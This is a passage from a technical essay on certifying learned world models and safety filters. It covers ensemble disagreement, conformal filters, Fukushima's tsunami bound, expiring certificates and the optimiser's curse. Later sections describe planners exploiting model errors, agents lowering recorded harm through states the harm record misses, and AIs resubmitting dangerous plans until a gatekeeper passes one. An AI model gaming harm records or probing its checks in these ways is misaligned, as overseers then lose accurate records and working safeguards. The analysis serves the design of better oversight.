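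When forecasts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement among the five predictors was high at first but soon fell to the level seen for familiar states. Over the same steps, the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The forecasts appeared to drift towards situations that were common in training. For example, a forecast that starts with an odd stumble might soon show an ordinary stride, which all five predictors were trained on, while the real figure falls over. The models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. When they received a new image at every step, their predictions stayed accurate.

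Models that work directly with joint positions and speeds usually produce forecasts that become unstable as errors build up. Disagreement grows too, so it is a useful warning.

Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as observations rather than definitive findings, and they tested only one family of latent models. They also consider disagreement a reliable measure of uncertainty about a single step. The slippery car is a partial exception, since disagreement was low there even for the next step. Together, the two papers are good evidence against using ensemble disagreement as the only check on a learned world model. If a decision module uses such a model to predict whether the robot can still stop three seconds from now, the prediction could be wrong even when disagreement is low.

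### The robot arm experiments

Cao and Bansal's second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted attempts, 1,286 of which failed. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then created mismatches by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying its camera images. Under these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

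UNISafe, the filter based on ensemble disagreement, had the lowest failure rate under these mismatches. It often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stopped the arm, which left many attempts unfinished, neither successes nor failures. Cao and Bansal defend their own filter's unfinished attempts by pointing out that these do less harm than a toppled vase, and by that standard UNISafe was the safer filter in this test.

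The third test used a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions and replayed them under each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs. A filter did well if it prevented the failures without disrupting the successes.

| Condition | Failures prevented |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | All four filters prevented many |
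| A sudden, forceful throw | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many; LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter prevented the most, and the next best prevented half as many |

The arm ran at 15 steps a second, so the old images were about two-thirds of a second out of date. Old images still look normal, which probably explains why UNISafe did worse with them than with the forceful throw. The recorded commands did not respond to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall the arm as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

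Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. They cap the radius to keep the search from considering unrealistic states, and this cap loosens the limit. With the settings for the simulated arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of the first 100 steps. With those for the real arm, it guarantees at most 62%, with 75% probability. The theorem does not cover errors in the safety function, so a collision could occur even when the prediction error is within the radius.

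It also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can break this assumption if its recovery movements do not appear in the calibration data. They state that the method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". The car avoided the obstacle because it had already made some prediction errors on the slippery patch. If the patch had started right beside the obstacle, the car might have had no time to react.

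### The tsunami bound at Fukushima

Mitsch and Platzer write that frequent violations of a monitor's test indicate an inadequate model, which people should then revise. The monitor cannot make that revision, and a good backup can make it seem less urgent. If the backup takes over ten times a day and nothing breaks, the operator may come to treat the alarms as normal, even though each one is evidence that the certificate's premises are wrong.

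The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station shows that people can have strong evidence against a bound for years without changing the protection based on it. Its designers in the 1960s allowed for a tsunami of about 3.1 m, the height a wave from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a nearby port. In 2002, the operator, TEPCO, recalculated the figure with a new method that Japanese engineers had agreed on and got 5.7 m. An update in 2009 gave 6.1 m. TEPCO modified some equipment in response.

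TEPCO had also made a trial calculation based on work by a government earthquake research body. That body thought a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. The calculation gave a flood height of up to 15.7 m. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami reached about 14 to 15 m at the site, where the ground around the four worst-affected reactors was 10 m above sea level. The water disabled most of the emergency power supply, and three reactors melted down.

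The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed these estimates in its 2015 report on the accident. It found that the measures TEPCO took after the earlier recalculations were insufficient, and noted that the trial result was similar to the 2011 flood levels. When the tsunami struck, experts were still evaluating the larger estimate, and TEPCO had taken no additional protective measures.

A runtime monitor that compared each wave with the design limit would have given no warning for forty years, and then the first wave to exceed the limit caused the disaster. The useful evidence came from a new theory about earthquakes. The estimate based on it proved right, but engineers had reasons to question it at the time because it had no local precedent. They could still have taken cheaper precautions while they investigated, such as protecting some emergency generators from flooding.

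### Expiry dates, owners and triggers

Under the fixed-term certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, a system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again by the expiry date. The bound therefore lapses if nobody renews it, instead of staying in force until someone challenges it, as an ordinary bound would.

Each renewal has to recheck the bound itself. If the engineer reruns the corridor proof every year with the same 0.1 m limit on pushes, it will pass every year, however strong the draughts have become. Even a review of the bound can fail. TEPCO recalculated its tsunami height twice, but its method left out the kind of earthquake that caused the 2011 tsunami.

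A named owner would have to decide whether new evidence changes the bound and record the reasons. US aviation regulators do this for the gust table, and have revised it several times. Nobody did it for the velocity limit in Ariane 5's software when the rocket's flight path changed. The owner of a bound for an AI system would also have to keep the system's parts consistent with each other. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, warns that the planner, the simulator, the monitors and the safety case may each treat uncertainty and operating limits differently. If the owner raises the limit on pushes to 0.12 m but the monitor keeps its old threshold, the robot will stop unnecessarily. Lowering the limit to 0.08 m without updating the monitor would let the robot keep running after pushes that the new certificate does not cover.

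A re-certification trigger is an event that reopens the certificate before it expires. The corridor robot's owner could agree on such triggers in advance.

| Trigger | Restriction until the owner decides |
|---|---|
| The monitor infers a push above 0.1 m | The robot stays out of that corridor |
| The backup takes over more than twice in a month | The robot runs at half speed |
| The robot gets new wheels or software, or moves to a new building | The robot does not operate |
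| A qualified engineer calculates that stronger pushes are possible | Staff keep the side door closed |

The last trigger addresses the problem at Fukushima because it does not require an accident or agreement among experts. The restriction applies while the experts argue, and the owner can lift it by giving reasons for rejecting the calculation. Without such a rule, the old bound stays in force during the argument, so anyone who benefits from it has a reason to ask for another study.

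If triggers are too sensitive, the robot spends much of its time under restrictions, and staff may start to approve renewals without reading them. A three-month review is acceptable for a gust table that changes every decade or two. But if an AI system's software or surroundings change every few weeks, the next trigger will usually arrive before the last review has finished, and the operator will have to either keep the system off most of the time or run it with a certificate that is usually out of date.

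## Whether a bound survives an AI that optimises against it

A change in the robot's policy can make a certificate out of date, just as new wheels or a new building can. Suppose the robot can reach its charger by a short corridor with a draughty side door or by a longer, sheltered one. Its old controller spent 1% of its steps in the short corridor, where the draught always pushed it beyond the engineer's error radius. The radius held everywhere else, so coverage in the log is 99%. The engineer then installs a planner that minimises travel time. The model leaves out the draught, so the planner always takes the short corridor, where coverage is zero, even though the building and the draught haven't changed.

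This planner chose the bad corridor because it was short. A planner that compares predicted risks also tends to select actions whose risk the model underestimates.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 routes, each with a true crash risk of 5%, and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. For any route chosen in advance, the estimate is right on average. A single estimate is at least 2.5 standard deviations too low only about once in 160 times, but among 100 estimates there is almost an even chance that at least one is. The lowest of the 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the truth, so the planner typically reports a risk of about 2.5% for a route whose true risk is 5%.

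Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the best-looking option and trusts its estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. A limit on the estimated risk gives little protection. A gatekeeper that rejects routes with an estimated risk above 3% stops any particular route about 98% of the time, but at least one of the 100 routes gets through about 90% of the time.

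The effect is strongest when the options are similar. With three equally good options, the chosen one is on average 0.85 standard deviations worse than estimated. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, this falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. They had earlier printed 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. A planner for a well-built machine is therefore vulnerable to this effect, because most of its options are about equally safe and the estimation errors determine which one looks best.

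If the errors are normally distributed, the safety margin needs to grow only slowly with the number of routes. To be 95% sure of not understating the risk of one route, the engineer adds 1.64 standard deviations to its estimate. To be 95% sure for all 100 routes at once, the engineer adds about 3.3 to each, and for a million routes about 5.3. But if the errors followed the Cauchy distribution, which Bailey found closely matches many scientific measurements, the margin for 100 routes would be about 100 times the margin for one.

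Another remedy is a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the average risk. If the true risks of the routes vary around 5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of one point, the planner should keep only a fifth of each estimate's distance from 5%, so an estimate of 2.5% becomes 4.5%. The correction depends on how much the true risks vary, which is hard to know for plans unlike any that people have tried.

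### Worst-case sets and lost slack

The optimiser's curse does not affect a worst-case bound. If no push ever exceeds 0.1 m, a proof that covers every push up to that size holds however many plans the AI has searched. But the bound must cover the effects of everything the AI can do. If the robot can open the side door, the 0.1 m must include any push from the draught that the open door lets in.

However, an optimiser can remove the slack that protects a system when the bound is slightly wrong. The original controller removes a fifth of the robot's offset at each step, which keeps the robot off the walls as long as pushes stay below 0.12 m. The assumed bound of 0.1 m could therefore be almost 20% too low without causing a collision. Suppose an AI redesigns the controller to save energy, and the verifier accepts any design that is safe for pushes of up to 0.1 m. Gentler steering uses less energy,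 so the AI removes barely more than a sixth of the offset at each step, which gives a position limit just under 0.6 m. Both controllers' certificates are valid, but a steady push of 0.101 m takes the redesigned robot into the wall.

### Planners that exploit a learned model

Researchers who train agents inside learned models have called the problem "model exploitation" since about 2018. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured it in published world models that predict the future from camera images. In one task, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences near those, and repeats. On 148 problems, the researchers carried out the planner's plan after every round of the search.

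| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. The cause was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but one in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimated how far actions would move the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. An ordinary check of prediction error had not revealed the problem.

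Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. Planning again during the task also helped, though a second plan is less useful if the first one causes an accident. On the door task, the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds and allows a second plan, which brought success to 88%.

A more powerful search method doesn't always exploit a model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared a planner that follows the model's gradients with planners that sample. All of them overestimated their returns by about two points, partly because of how the model learned to value outcomes. The paper found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did.

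*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general result. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another while reality ranks them the other way round. If an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from models that rank all policies correctly and degenerate cases in which every policy scores the same. Many such reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a large one becomes possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and for every state and action the model's probabilities are within δ of the true ones. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon is at most

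H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the horizon is about 33 steps, or 3.3 seconds for a controller that takes ten steps a second. Planning ten times as far requires a model about 100 times more accurate. The formula also requires a worst-case bound on the model's error, δ, over all states and actions, which an engineer has to obtain some other way.

### Pessimism and its price

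The usual remedy is pessimism, which penalises plans that rely on uncertain predictions. Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, which raised success on the door task from 39% to 61%. Retraining the model on corrected data gave 82%, so pessimism closed about half of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may be due to errors the predictors share, like those that made the earlier ensemble miss the slippery patch.

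The paper's remedy did better, at 76%. A small second network takes each pair of successive predicted states and infers the total action that would connect them. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. This catches plans that are inconsistent with the model's predictions, but gives no bound on how often a consistent plan fails.

Pessimism also makes an AI less useful. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, points out that an agent kept where its model is reliable cannot find improvements outside the model's data. For example, a hospital scheduler that may only repeat familiar rotas is easier to certify than one that invents better ones, but the hospital gains little from it.

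### Accounting for the change of policy

Conformal prediction can correct for a distribution shift that the AI itself causes, if the engineer knows enough about how the AI chooses. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, developed such a method for protein engineers, who fit a model to measured proteins and then use it to propose better ones. The new proteins differ from the old ones because the model selected them. Like corrections for ordinary covariate shift, the method gives more weight to past errors on proteins that the design procedure is likely to propose. But the proposals depend on the data, so the method recalculates the probability of proposing each measured protein as if that protein had been the new case.

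The method requires the engineer to know how likely each protein was to appear in the training data and how likely the procedure is to propose it. Every protein that the procedure might propose must have had some chance of appearing in the training data, and the relationship between a protein and its measured quality must stay the same. Under these conditions, the method's coverage was close to its 90% target in simulated design experiments. In another experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of the proteins proposed under the strongest optimisation received an infinite interval, which gives no information about their quality.

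A coverage guarantee for one policy does not extend to choosing the best-looking of many policies, because the optimiser's curse then returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting from a policy already known to be safe. The method caps how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does, then raises the cap step by step until the estimated risk reaches the user's tolerance. In one test, a small language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy a constraint. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint, but the cap kept violations under control.

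The guarantee covers the average risk and assumes that the situations the AI meets do not change. It also weakens over long plans. If the new policy takes each action at most five times as often as the safe one, a single action is at most five times as likely to cause harm. Over ten actions, the factor can reach 5¹⁰, or almost ten million.

Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that the chosen policy itself is safe with high probability. They estimate the largest amount by which any candidate's risk could be understated and add that margin to every estimate, as in the example with 100 routes. Their proof covers a fixed, finite list of candidates and is exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. It also requires every action to keep some minimum probability, which excludes a planner that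 always takes its single best action.

These methods assume that an action has the same effects whoever takes it and however often. But a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so a new driving policy can change how pedestrians walk. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore change the car's policy in small steps and enlarge the error radius each time. Suppose the measured radius is 1.2 m, and a pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.5 m for every 1 m/s² by which the car changes its planned acceleration. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the path shifts by at most 0.2 m, and the new radius is 1.4 m. The engineer then collects data under the new policy and recalculates the radius.

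The 0.5 m is also an uncertainty bound, and a log from one policy cannot establish it. A pedestrian who jumps back only when a car exceeds a certain speed would violate any such limit, because a tiny change in the car's speed could greatly change the pedestrian's path.

### Harm and recorded harm

An optimiser can also exploit the way people measure harm. Suppose a switch in the robot's front bumper records collisions. As long as every collision presses the switch, no log, however long, can distinguish a theory that predicts collisions from one that predicts recorded collisions. Their predictions differ only when the switch misses a collision, for example when the robot scrapes a wall with its side. If the old controller never did this, the log contains no such case. A planner that minimises recorded collisions would rate a route with frequent scrapes as perfectly safe, because the switch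 records none of them.

Bengio and colleagues describe the general case as a state with two parts, one for harm and one for everything else. The record of harm is accurate except when the second part takes certain unusual values, and an agent can lower its recorded harm by reaching those values. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the agent's search includes them. More data can then make the problem worse, because each unrecorded harm counts as evidence that the action that caused it is safe.

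A Bayesian guardrail that still has both theories in its plausible set can block the first attempt to interfere with the records, if the theory about harm treats such interference as harmful. An independent measurement that the AI can't influence, such as a regular inspection of the walls for scratches, would help distinguish the two theories. A worst-case proof has a similar weakness if its specification limits recorded collisions rather than actual ones, because the proof can then be correct while the robot damages the building.

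### Keeping the AI to familiar conditions

A defender of guaranteed safe AI can reply that the gatekeeper can restrict the AI to the conditions in which engineers established the bound. In the first example, the gatekeeper would close the short corridor, and the error radius would hold again. This is a good answer when engineers know which conditions matter and the gatekeeper can observe them, but it is much weaker if nobody recorded which corridor the robot was in, because the gatekeeper then has no condition to enforce.

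A plan can also be unlike the training data even when each of its actions is familiar. Tian and colleagues tried limiting every action to the range in the training data, which raised success on the door task only from 39% to 52%. On another task, moving a cube with a robot arm, only 3% of the planned actions had been outside the range. The limit left the share of lost problems at 16%, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly. A gatekeeper would have to check whole sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with their length that any log covers only a tiny fraction of them.

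The AI may also search for plans that pass the gatekeeper. Suppose a gatekeeper that relies on estimates wrongly approves 1% of dangerous plans. If an AI submits 100 dangerous plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The gatekeeper can limit the number of attempts or require a larger margin after each refusal. A gatekeeper that checks plans against the worst case in a set that contains reality needs neither precaution, because it rejects a dangerous plan every time the AI submits it.

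The operator can make the restriction as tight as they want. With the tightest cap in Prinster and colleagues' method, the new policy is the same as the safe one, so the old evidence applies in full, but the AI adds nothing. Loosening the cap gives the new policy more room to improve on the safe one, but also takes it further from the conditions in which the risk was measured.
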